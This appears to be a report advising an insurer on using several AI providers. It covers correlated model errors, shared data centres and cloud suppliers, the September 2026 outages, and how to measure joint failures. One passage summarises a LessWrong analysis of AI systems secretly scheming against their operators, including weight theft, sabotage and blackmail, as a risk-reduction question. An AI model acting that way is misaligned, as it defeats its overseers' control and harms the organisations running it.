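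Correlations can also change over time. National stock markets, for example, tend to move together more closely under stress, so spreading money across countries helps less when investors most need it. The insurer could likewise underestimate how often its models fail together. Suppose its test claims came from a quiet month and included none of the 5% that every model gets wrong. It would find that each model was wrong 5.3% of the time and that the errors were independent, so it would expect a majority of three to be wrong on eight claims in 1,000. If a storm later raised the share of difficult claims to 20%, the majority would be wrong on about 206 in 1,000.

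### Standbys, splits and the shape of harm

For a standby that covers outages, the insurer mainly needs to know how often both services are down at once. If each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and the outages are independent, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime has a cause that stops both, they are down together for about nine and a half hours a year. Adding a third service exposed to the same cause would reduce that by only about 40 minutes.

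A split is different because only one model answers each claim, so nothing corrects a bad answer. Suppose each provider has a 1% chance in a given year of being compromised by an attacker who then controls its decisions. With one provider, there is a 1% chance that all of a day's 1,000 decisions are bad, so the expected number of bad decisions is 10. With four providers deciding 250 claims each, the expected number is 4 × 1% × 250, which is also 10. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one provider is compromised rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. The chance that every provider is compromised in the same year drops from 1% to one in 100 million.

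That last figure is much less reliable than the others. If half of each provider's 1% risk comes from an attack that would reach all four, the chance that all four fail is 0.5%, so using four providers instead of one only halves the risk of total failure.

A joint decision would protect individual claims better. With three models voting, an attacker needs to control two of them, and the chance of that is about 0.03% if the attacks are independent. As long as the remaining models are right, the expected number of decisions the attacker can change falls from 10 to about 0.3. But an attack that reaches all the providers would defeat the vote too.

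A split leaves the average number of bad decisions unchanged, so its value depends on how harm grows with that number. Cleo, writing on the online forum LessWrong, models the danger in a related problem as s^η, where s is the share of AI systems that have gone bad. Harm grows faster than the share when η is above 1 and more slowly when η is below 1.

Here is what this means for the four providers, if the harm from losing all 1,000 decisions counts as 100.

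| How harm grows | Harm if one of four providers falls | Expected harm, one provider | Expected harm, four providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than the share (η = 2) | 6.25 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| In proportion to the share (η = 1) | 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| More slowly than the share (η = ½) | 50 | 1.00 | 1.98 |

Harm could easily grow faster than the number of bad decisions. If the insurer's staff can reopen 300 claims a day, they can correct all 250 decisions from one bad provider in a day, but if all 1,000 decisions are bad, 700 customers have to wait. The insurer might also survive paying 250 fraudulent claims but go bankrupt paying 1,000.

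Adding providers can also increase risk, most clearly the risk of data theft. If every provider can read the insurer's whole customer database, an attacker who breaks into any one of them can steal all of it. Splitting the work among four providers then raises the yearly chance of a full leak from 1% to 3.9%, without reducing the damage. The insurer could avoid much of this risk by letting each provider see only the records for the claims it handles. The same problem arises wherever one bad decision is enough to cause the full damage, such as when a single approval releases a very large payment.

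An extra provider can also be riskier than those the insurer already has. If an attacker has a 3% chance of compromising the fourth provider instead of 1%, the expected number of bad decisions rises from 10 to 15. The split is then worthwhile only if harm grows somewhat faster than the number of bad decisions.

Cleo considers the danger that an AI system might secretly scheme against the people who run it. Copies of one model are probably either all scheming or all innocent, while a mixture of models is more likely to contain at least one schemer and one innocent model. In a worked example, one type of model is less likely to scheme than nine others, and η sets how fast the danger grows with the share of schemers. A mixture is safest when η is 5, but using only the most trusted type is safest when η is 1 or less. Cleo thinks the danger probably grows faster than the share of schemers, because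 one honest model could expose the rest. Cleo's strongest counterexamples are theft of secrets, sabotage of research and blackmail, which a few schemers might manage without help.

A commenter on the post was less sure, and gave a counter-example. Suppose a scheming model has a 30% chance of stealing its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, when every AI in the organisation is a copy of it. If there is an even chance that the chosen model is scheming, the overall risk is 15%. A mixture that certainly contains some schemers is better only if the honest models obstruct them enough to bring their chance of success below 15%. The commenter expected the honest models to help but didn't know whether they would help that much, and suggested testing this.

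## Find out what the providers share

Models from different companies can run in the same building, depend on the same network company or be trained on the same text. The insurer can find some of these links in advance by listing what each model needs to work, one layer at a time, and looking for names that appear more than once. Sharing a building or network mostly creates a risk that the models will go down together. Shared training data is much harder to detect, and mostly leads models to make the same mistakes.

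### Buildings, clouds and chips

AI providers rent much of their computing power, sometimes from each other. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). Its owner, SpaceX, had bought xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the rival model Grok, earlier that year. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that Anthropic got all of Colossus 1, mainly to answer requests from Claude subscribers, and was also taking capacity in the newer Colossus 2. An insurer with Claude as its main model and Grok as its standby would have relied on SpaceX for the standby and for some of the computing behind the main model.

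The insurer's contract with Anthropic probably wouldn't have mentioned this. The terms of the lease came out because SpaceX had to file a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, reserved the right to take the computing back if Anthropic's AI does things that "harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

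Contracts can help identify the cloud companies a provider uses. A provider that handles personal data usually gives customers a list of subprocessors, the other firms that handle the data on its behalf. The list doesn't show which data center will process a given claim, or whether the provider could move the work if that data center lost power.

A provider with many suppliers may still have little spare capacity. According to VKTR (2026), Anthropic has agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia, the data-centre company Fluidstack, and SpaceX, but the Google and Broadcom capacity only starts to arrive in 2027. Anthropic raised customers' usage limits on the day it announced the SpaceX lease, in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. At least some of the new capacity therefore went to serving more requests, and customers can't tell how much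 Anthropic holds in reserve.

Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, as Plushcap noted in a summary of the same announcement. A fault in one family, such as the compiler bug that made Claude Haiku 3.5 worse in 2025, needn't stop the others. But customers can't see which chips handled their requests.

### Networks, logins, hosts and routers

A model can be working while users are unable to reach it. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and a fault there on 18 November 2025 cut many users off from both ChatGPT and Claude. If the insurer's staff sign in to every AI tool through one company account, a fault in the account system also locks them out of all the tools at once. The insurer's own IT department can check whether the tools share a login this way, but the providers can't.

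Status pages are the best public record of outages, but they seldom explain them. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) lists the times and affected products for a fault in July 2026 but gives no cause. xAI's *Models unavailable* (2026), which covers a January outage of an hour and 43 minutes, ends with a promise to share details later that day.

Independent trackers can miss incidents. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) counts no xAI incidents that month, even though xAI itself had posted that outage. A few days later, BlueFlame AI's product had about ten hours of intermittent Grok errors, according to IsDown's *xAI Grok Sporadic Errors* (2026). The insurer would do better to keep its own timestamped log of failed requests.

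The insurer can get Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. Using all three clouds protects the insurer against an outage at one of them, but not against the model's own mistakes or a withdrawal like Fable 5's.

The insurer knows the router better than any other layer because it chose it. But people using the router may not be able to tell a router fault from a provider fault. Duke University reported trouble with its AI Gateway on 5 September 2026, and after its technicians identified the problem, their update named Anthropic's models (Duke IT's *AI Gateway* (2026)).

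### The model behind the product

Two products from different companies can depend on the same model. Cursor, a programming tool, had errors for more than three hours on 24 August 2026 because of what it called "an upstream Anthropic issue", according to Pulsetic's *Cursor Status · History · Incident #6634* (2026). A software team that kept Cursor as a backup for Anthropic's Claude Code would have gained nothing that day if it had set Cursor to use Claude. Vendors' status pages sometimes reveal such links, but it is safer to ask each vendor which model it uses and to have the contract require notice before the model changes.

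Companies can also build a new model on top of an old one, or train it on an old one's answers, which is called distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, did both openly in January 2025. It took several models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and trained them further on answers from its own R1 model. An insurer that used one of the Llama-based models alongside an ordinary Llama model would have had models from two providers, but both would have come from the Llama family.

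DeepSeek published that family tree, but providers of closed models rarely publish theirs. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to develop competing models, so a company that had done so would have good reason not to disclose it. Providers describe their training data only in broad terms, such as public web pages and licensed text. A reader can suspect from these descriptions that two rivals' training data overlaps heavily, but can't measure the overlap.

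### The outages of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, US time. Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages were common but that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of Pacific time.

| Service | Errors began | Errors ended | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
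| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue", with no details |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at the Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 for the main fault; OpenAI closed the incident at 16:55 | A "routing error" |

Anthropic posted its first notice at 13:26 and said 15 minutes later that it had identified the cause. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026) shows faults in models ranging from Opus 4.6 to the new Fable 5.1, so switching to an older Claude model would have helped little. By 15:25 all but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had recovered. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that Grok's services for the eastern and western United States both failed. Having two regional addresses therefore didn't protect Grok's customers either.

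OpenAI's times are less certain. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) puts OpenAI's first notice at 14:43 and its fix at 15:17, which matches what OpenAI told reporters. Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026) puts them at 14:58 and 15:50. OpenAI may have corrected the times later, or there may have been a second period of errors, as Xinhua believed. Duke University, which used both companies' models, didn't close its notice about OpenAI until 18:33 (Duke IT, *AI*, 2026).

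If the insurer had used Claude with Grok as its standby, both would have been down at the same time for two hours and 46 minutes, delaying about 115 of the day's 1,000 claims. With OpenAI as the standby, the overlap would have been 34 minutes, delaying about 24 claims. It would have been 93 minutes if OpenAI's errors continued until Claude recovered.

During the outage, switching to Claude on another company's cloud might have worked as well as switching to a second provider. Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the fault affected Claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Anthropic's own programming interface (API). The spokesperson didn't mention Claude on other companies' clouds.

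Some people blamed a cloud or network company for the outages. Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally and that reports to the contrary were incorrect (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*). Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google hadn't acknowledged a fault and its service history showed none, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

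The strongest hint of a common cause came from SpaceXAI. It apologised for the Memphis outage to Grok's users and to "our impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), but didn't name the partners or explain what had gone wrong. Anthropic is the best-known tenant, but Willison noted that Google had bought capacity too, and measuredai, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, counts the Pentagon among the customers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned an outside cause in comments to WIRED, and nobody has confirmed a common cause.

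### A shared building, moving users or chance

A fault in Memphis would explain why Claude and Grok failed within seven minutes of each other. Claude's errors began first, which counts slightly against this explanation, but the two companies may have noticed the same fault at different speeds. Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok, possibly because Anthropic moved work to its other suppliers.

The type of error is also consistent with this explanation. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that Claude users saw "Overloaded" messages, as they might if Anthropic had suddenly lost many of its machines. But this is weak evidence, because users saw the same message during a similar outage on 24 August, for which IsDown mentions no problem in Memphis.

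It is also unclear which site failed. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that SpaceX had rented out Colossus 1 after struggling to connect it to its other data centres. If Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, a fault confined to that site should not have affected Grok. In that case, the fault must have been at Colossus 2, where both companies have machines, or in something that serves several sites, such as a power or network connection. Either SpaceXAI or Anthropic could settle this by saying where the fault was.

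The Memphis fault doesn't explain ChatGPT's failure well. OpenAI's trouble started 80 minutes after Claude's, and OpenAI gave a different cause. Some people on X suggested that users who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. Activity did rise at Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot during an earlier ChatGPT outage, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?*. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity were all down on the same morning (Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024)). Perplexity blamed a surge in requests, but Claude's error message indicated a problem with its website.

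ChatGPT failed last in September, which fits this theory, but other details fit less well. Its users got 404 errors, which normally mean that a page can't be found, not that the server is too busy. OpenAI also fixed the routing error by 15:17, while Claude and Grok were still down and their users presumably still wanted an alternative. A surge in traffic could have helped to trigger the error, for instance if engineers redirected traffic in a hurry, but OpenAI hasn't suggested that. Users switching services can't easily explain the first two failures either, because Claude's users had only seven minutes to overwhelm Grok, and SpaceXAI blamed its data centre.

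Chance explains more overlapping outages than people usually assume. IsDown counted 24 Anthropic incidents in January 2026, lasting about 89 hours in total, and 14 OpenAI incidents, lasting about 45 hours. Even if these were unrelated, both companies would have had an incident open at the same time for roughly five hours that month. Most of the incidents were minor. At January's rate, there is about a 7% chance that OpenAI would have a new incident during the three hours and 44 minutes when Claude or Grok was down. The chance was probably somewhat higher on a weekday morning, when engineers are at work making changes.

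The near-simultaneous failure of Claude and Grok is harder to explain by chance. At January's rate, the probability that an Anthropic incident of any size would start within seven minutes of a given Grok outage is about 1 in 130. If we count only incidents that IsDown classed as major, as it did this one, the probability falls to about 1 in 640. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026) lists 16 major Anthropic incidents for that month, and at that rate the probability would have been about 1 in 180. These odds slightly overstate how unusual the coincidence was, because people calculate them only after something striking happens.

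The most likely explanation, though still a guess, is that the Memphis fault stopped Grok and contributed to Claude's outage, and that OpenAI made an unrelated mistake the same morning. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't judge how likely such a failure is to recur when providers don't establish the cause. The insurer could ask for a contract term requiring the provider to explain every long outage in writing, including whether another company's facility was involved.

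### A map of three providers

The table applies the same layers to the three companies. "Unknown" marks what the notices, announcements and news reports above don't settle. SpaceX appears under both Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which is a reason not to choose Grok as the only backup for Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI look more separate, but an insurer that rented both companies' models through Amazon would itself give them a common host. The insurer's own version of the table needs a date on each entry, because Anthropic's entries changed considerably in a single month.

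| Layer | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | SpaceXAI (Grok) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | All of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, near Memphis; full list unknown | Sites that ran ChatGPT on 3 September unknown | SpaceX's Memphis sites; which one failed is unknown |
| Computing suppliers | Amazon, Google with Broadcom, Microsoft with Nvidia, Fluidstack, SpaceX | Microsoft among others; how the work is divided is unknown | SpaceX, its parent; others unknown |
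| Chips | Amazon, Google and Nvidia | Nvidia among others; mix unknown | Nvidia; others unknown |
| Network | Cloudflare in November 2025; now unknown | Cloudflare in November 2025; now unknown | Unknown |
| Login service | Unknown | Failed along with ChatGPT on 3 September; supplier unknown | Unknown |
| Other hosts | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Unknown |
| Router | The customer's choice, and shared if one router serves all three | Same | Same |
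| Base model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one; other links unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training data | Overlap with rivals unknown | Overlap with rivals unknown | Overlap with rivals unknown |
| Training on rivals' outputs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

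## Measure how often the models are wrong together

To find out whether its models will misjudge the same claim, the insurer has to give them the same questions and count the mistakes they share, because it can't learn this from a list of shared suppliers. Software engineers ran this kind of test in the 1980s on programs written by people, and argued about the result for decades.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

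Knight and Leveson tested the central assumption of N-version programming, that programs written separately fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with the others. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

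Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so studying in different places hadn't prevented them.

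One of these faults was a mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did.

Avizienis and three of his former students attacked the experiment, blaming "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers" for the result. They argued that stricter development would have removed most of the faults, and that identical faults had been rare in their own experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, and that the critics had published no test of whether programs fail independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics,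 John Kelly, later ran such a test on 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

That seems to settle the narrow question, at least for programs like these. But Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called the correlation of faults debatable in 2005. (Lyu was another of the critics.)

The results partly supported both sides on how much the correlation matters. A single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, and a group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once in a million. Using three programs therefore removed about 94% of the failures, but left roughly 40 times as many as expected under independence.

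Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code by themselves. They had 23 models from several providers write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. On 429 of a million inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a smaller proportional reduction than with the students' programs.

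Changing the programming language made almost no difference. Shape of Code counted the joint failures within each language and got between 424 and 426. Since these inputs are all among the same 429, at least 416 of them must have made two or more programs fail in each of the three languages. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson hadn't thought their specification was the cause, but the insurer should consider whether its own instructions could be. If it gives three models the same unclear instruction about hail, it has itself created a common cause of failure, and rewriting the instruction may help more than adding a fourth provider.

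*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers more varied tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if failures were independent. When all three programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30%.

### The same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests show whether two models that are both wrong also choose the same wrong answer. The 60% figure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* comes from 71 models that each answered 14,042 four-option questions. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 12.7% by chance.

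Agreeing on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict is only weak evidence that two models share flaws, though. Some wrong options are usually more plausible than others, so two models with nothing in common except a weak grasp of the subject would still agree more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figure. If the key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, the researcher records a shared error.

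The provider mattered less on the leaderboard with 71 models than on the larger one. On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing a basic design about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added only 5. The first pattern is more worrying for an insurer that plans to buy the best model from each of three companies.

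Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, stood out from the other pairs. They were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Neither company had publicly described a direct link between the models. This result doesn't prove that one model was derived from the other, but an insurer that saw it should ask both vendors whether the models are related before paying for them as separate checks.

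Even when every model is wrong, they don't always agree. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions. If they had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most common wrong answer. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, so on some of these questions disagreement would have warned the user. Disagreement would have given less warning in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Insurance claims may be more like those legal questions than like general-knowledge questions.

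### Better models and model judges

Comparing pairs fairly requires a correction for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% without sharing anything. A measure called error consistency, κ, removes this effect:

κ = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches).

The measure is 0 when two models are both right or both wrong only as often as independent models with the same accuracy would be, and 1 when they are always right and wrong together. In the earlier example, where every model fails on the same 5% of claims, two models are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of claims. That gives (0.905 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.47. The result equals ρ because the two models are equally accurate.

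Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounted for the probability each model gave to each option. They then sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

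This supports the similar finding in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, but the two results aren't fully independent because both projects used the same public leaderboard. Nearly all the models they tested are also well behind today's best.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark written answers without seeing the answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, with 51% right against 41%. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. If the insurer uses one model to check another, the checker is therefore most likely to miss the mistakes that the two share.

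### When every model fails

Chen measured the error correlation ρ between pairs of newer models, using 15 models from nine providers. On a mixed set of questions, the average was 0.53 for two models from the same provider and 0.46 for two from different providers. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

If the insurer's models behaved like those on the mixed set and were each wrong on 10% of claims, a second model from the same provider would repeat about 58 of every 100 mistakes the first one made, and a model from another provider would repeat about 51. In a related trial, repeated answers from a single model had a correlation of 0.80, which at the same error rate would mean repeating 82 of the 100. These figures come from somewhat different tests, but they suggest that using a different model reduces shared mistakes more than changing provider does. A second provider still protects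 against outages and bans that may affect all of the first provider's models.

Chen also estimated the all-wrong rate, β, with up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

| Questions | Models | All models wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
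| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate-level science, with answer options | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–2.8% |
| Graduate-level science, without options | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

Each row has at most 17 questions that every model got wrong, so the differences between mathematics and programming mean little. The first row is the case in which the Gaussian copula underestimated β by a factor of about 2.5 (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). The copula was fitted to how often pairs of models failed together, and it predicted 2.1%.

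The gap disappeared for pairs of models and widened as Chen added more, so an insurer using three models should expect a smaller error than one using dozens. Either insurer can avoid the error by directly counting the claims that all its models got wrong.

Results on the science questions depend heavily on the test's format. If 18 models guessed at random among four options, all 18 would be wrong on only about one question in 180, because at least one would usually pick the right answer by chance. Random guesses are rarely correct when no options are given. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% with options to 51% without them.

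The exact size of the rise is less certain. Chen used different numbers of models for the two versions, and a panel of five AI judges decided whether each written answer matched the reference. β is 12.7% if a majority of the judges must accept an answer, 24% if all five must, and 3.8% if one is enough. All three figures are above zero, so the rise looks real.

An insurer that wants models to estimate repair costs should therefore test them without suggesting any amounts. If it tests them by asking them to choose from four amounts, it will probably overestimate how often at least one model gets the answer right.

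### Different companies, the same caution

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model from another family would make different mistakes. Several models received the same 300 claims, with the same evidence for each, and had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting, or was insufficient.

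The two most similar models came from different companies. Alibaba's larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma had an error consistency of 0.78, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims they both got wrong. The larger and smaller Qwen models scored only 0.52. The score for the larger Qwen and Gemma was almost as high as the 0.83 that the smaller Qwen scored against a vote of five of its own readings.

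The larger Qwen and Gemma seem to have shared a habit of answering "not enough information" more than a set of false beliefs. In one case, the claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence described the crime and the sentence without naming the men. The smaller Qwen accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, but the larger Qwen and Gemma both said there was not enough information. The larger Qwen gave 141 wrong verdicts, and 113 of them were of this kind.

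In the insurer's case, that joint error would be relatively harmless. If both models mark claims as needing more evidence when they don't, too many claims go to human staff, but no valid claim is refused. A count of joint errors should therefore separate wrong refusals, wrong payments and unnecessary referrals.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tried a procedure in which some models quote evidence and another, the auditor, checks the quotations. When the procedure reached a verdict on claims that the larger Qwen had got wrong on its own, the verdict was wrong in 24 of 52 cases with a Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 with a Gemma auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but the results don't show the independence that the researchers had expected from a second model family.

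This single experiment tested fairly small open models, compressed and with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Nvidia's Nemotron differed more, scoring 0.28 against the smaller Qwen, but it was right on only 99 claims, compared with 186 for the smaller Qwen. The study is good evidence that using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors, but it doesn't show that the leading commercial models would behave the same way.

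### Run the test on the organisation's own claims

The published results disagree enough that the insurer needs to take its own measurements. It should start with a random sample of closed claims, ideally recent ones that no model could have seen in training. The right outcome for each claim should come from a senior assessor or a completed appeal, not from one of the candidate models. Storm claims need a separate sample, because a random sample from a quiet year will contain too few of them.

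Each model then gets the documents and instructions it would get in daily work. The insurer should save the full answer, the model's exact version and the settings, and mark each answer right or wrong. If the marking software makes mistakes, the insurer can mark the saved answers again. An early version of Chen's marking program got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points, and Chen could correct this without asking the models again. Some reasoning models used up their text allowance before answering, so Chen raised the allowance instead of counting the blanks as errors.

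Suppose the insurer tests models A, B and C on 1,000 closed claims, each with four possible outcomes. A is wrong on 80, B on 100 and C on 120. A and B are both wrong on 35 claims and choose the same wrong outcome on 21 of them. All three are wrong on 20.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1,000 minus the wrong claims, divided by 1,000 | 92%, 90% and 88% | The same |
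| A and B both wrong | Count the claims | 35 | 80 × 100 / 1,000 = 8 |
| ρ for A and B | (0.035 − 0.008) / √(0.08 × 0.92 × 0.10 × 0.90) | 0.33 | 0 |
| A and B agree when both are wrong | 21 / 35 | 60% | 33%, if they chose at random |
| β | 20 / 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.08 × 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.1% |

On 21 claims in 1,000, A and B would give the same wrong answer, and the insurer would have no reason to look further. On the other 14 claims that both got wrong, their different answers would alert it. No method of choosing among the three models' answers could be right on more than 98% of all the claims, six percentage points better than A alone.

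Somebody should read all 20 claims that every model got wrong. Some may have a wrong outcome on file, in which case the models were right and β is too high. Others may share a misleading photograph or an ambiguous policy clause. The insurer can often fix those problems without changing any model.

An insurer choosing among many models should keep some claims out of the first test. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and the pair with the fewest joint errors will probably have scored well partly by luck. Testing that pair again on the unused claims gives a fairer figure. The models may cost little to run, and the assessors' time is likely to be the larger expense. Chen reports that experiments with up to 67 models cost about $270 in total, though long claim files with photographs would cost more.

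### How many claims are enough

The 2.0% in the example is an estimate, with an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval of 1.2% to 3.1%. The insurer would see 20 or more all-wrong claims only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 1.2%, and 20 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 3.1%. Common statistics software can calculate this interval. Shape of Code warns that the usual bell-curve shortcut is unreliable when failures are rare.

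A test in which the models were never all wrong on the same claim doesn't show that β is zero. The upper end of the interval is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n), where n is the number of claims. For Chen's 130 science questions, the upper end is 2.8%. An insurer with the same result could still have 28 claims a day on which every model was wrong.

| Claims tested | Highest plausible β if no claim defeats every model | Interval if 2% of claims do |
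|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 0.2–7.0% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 0.7–4.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.2–3.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.07% | 1.6–2.4% |

For ordinary claims, 1,000 trials is probably a reasonable start, because that is enough to distinguish a β of 2% from 5%. Testing can't establish the extremely low failure rates that aircraft controls need. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independence at those rates. Even showing that β is below one in a million would take about 3.7 million trials with no joint failures.

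The insurer should repeat the test whenever a provider changes a model or the insurer's staff change the instructions. Reusing the same claims makes the comparison more precise, and adding some new ones each time keeps the set current. The insurer should be cautious about small changes in the results. When Pavlíček and colleagues compared the smaller Qwen's single reading with the vote of five readings that saw the evidence in different orders, 8% of claims were right under one method and wrong under the other. They calculated that 300 claims were enough to reliably detect accuracy differences of roughly four to eight points in most comparisons, but not a difference of three points. Before blaming an update for a change, the insurer can run an unchanged model twice to learn how much its own results vary.

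## Choose how the answers are combined

In the insurer's test, model A was right on 92% of claims, and at least one of the three models was right on 98%. The rule for combining the answers determines how much of that six-point difference the insurer gains. In most trials, simple rules captured little of it, and some did worse than the best model alone.

### Let a router pick one model

Besides switching models when one fails, a router can read the question, predict which model is most likely to answer it correctly, and send the question only to that model. The insurer then pays for one answer per claim. The drawback is that the router has to choose before any model has answered.

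*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five sets of questions. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and one of them just looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on those. Even the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than a perfect one, which would choose a model with the right answer whenever there was one.

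The routers had mostly learned which models were good overall, and that doesn't help much in choosing a model for a particular question. On one set, the questions that at most three of nine models got right were 14% of the total but caused about 65% of the shortfall. Thirteen times as much training data and better ways of reading the question together improved eight routers by only 1.2 points on average.

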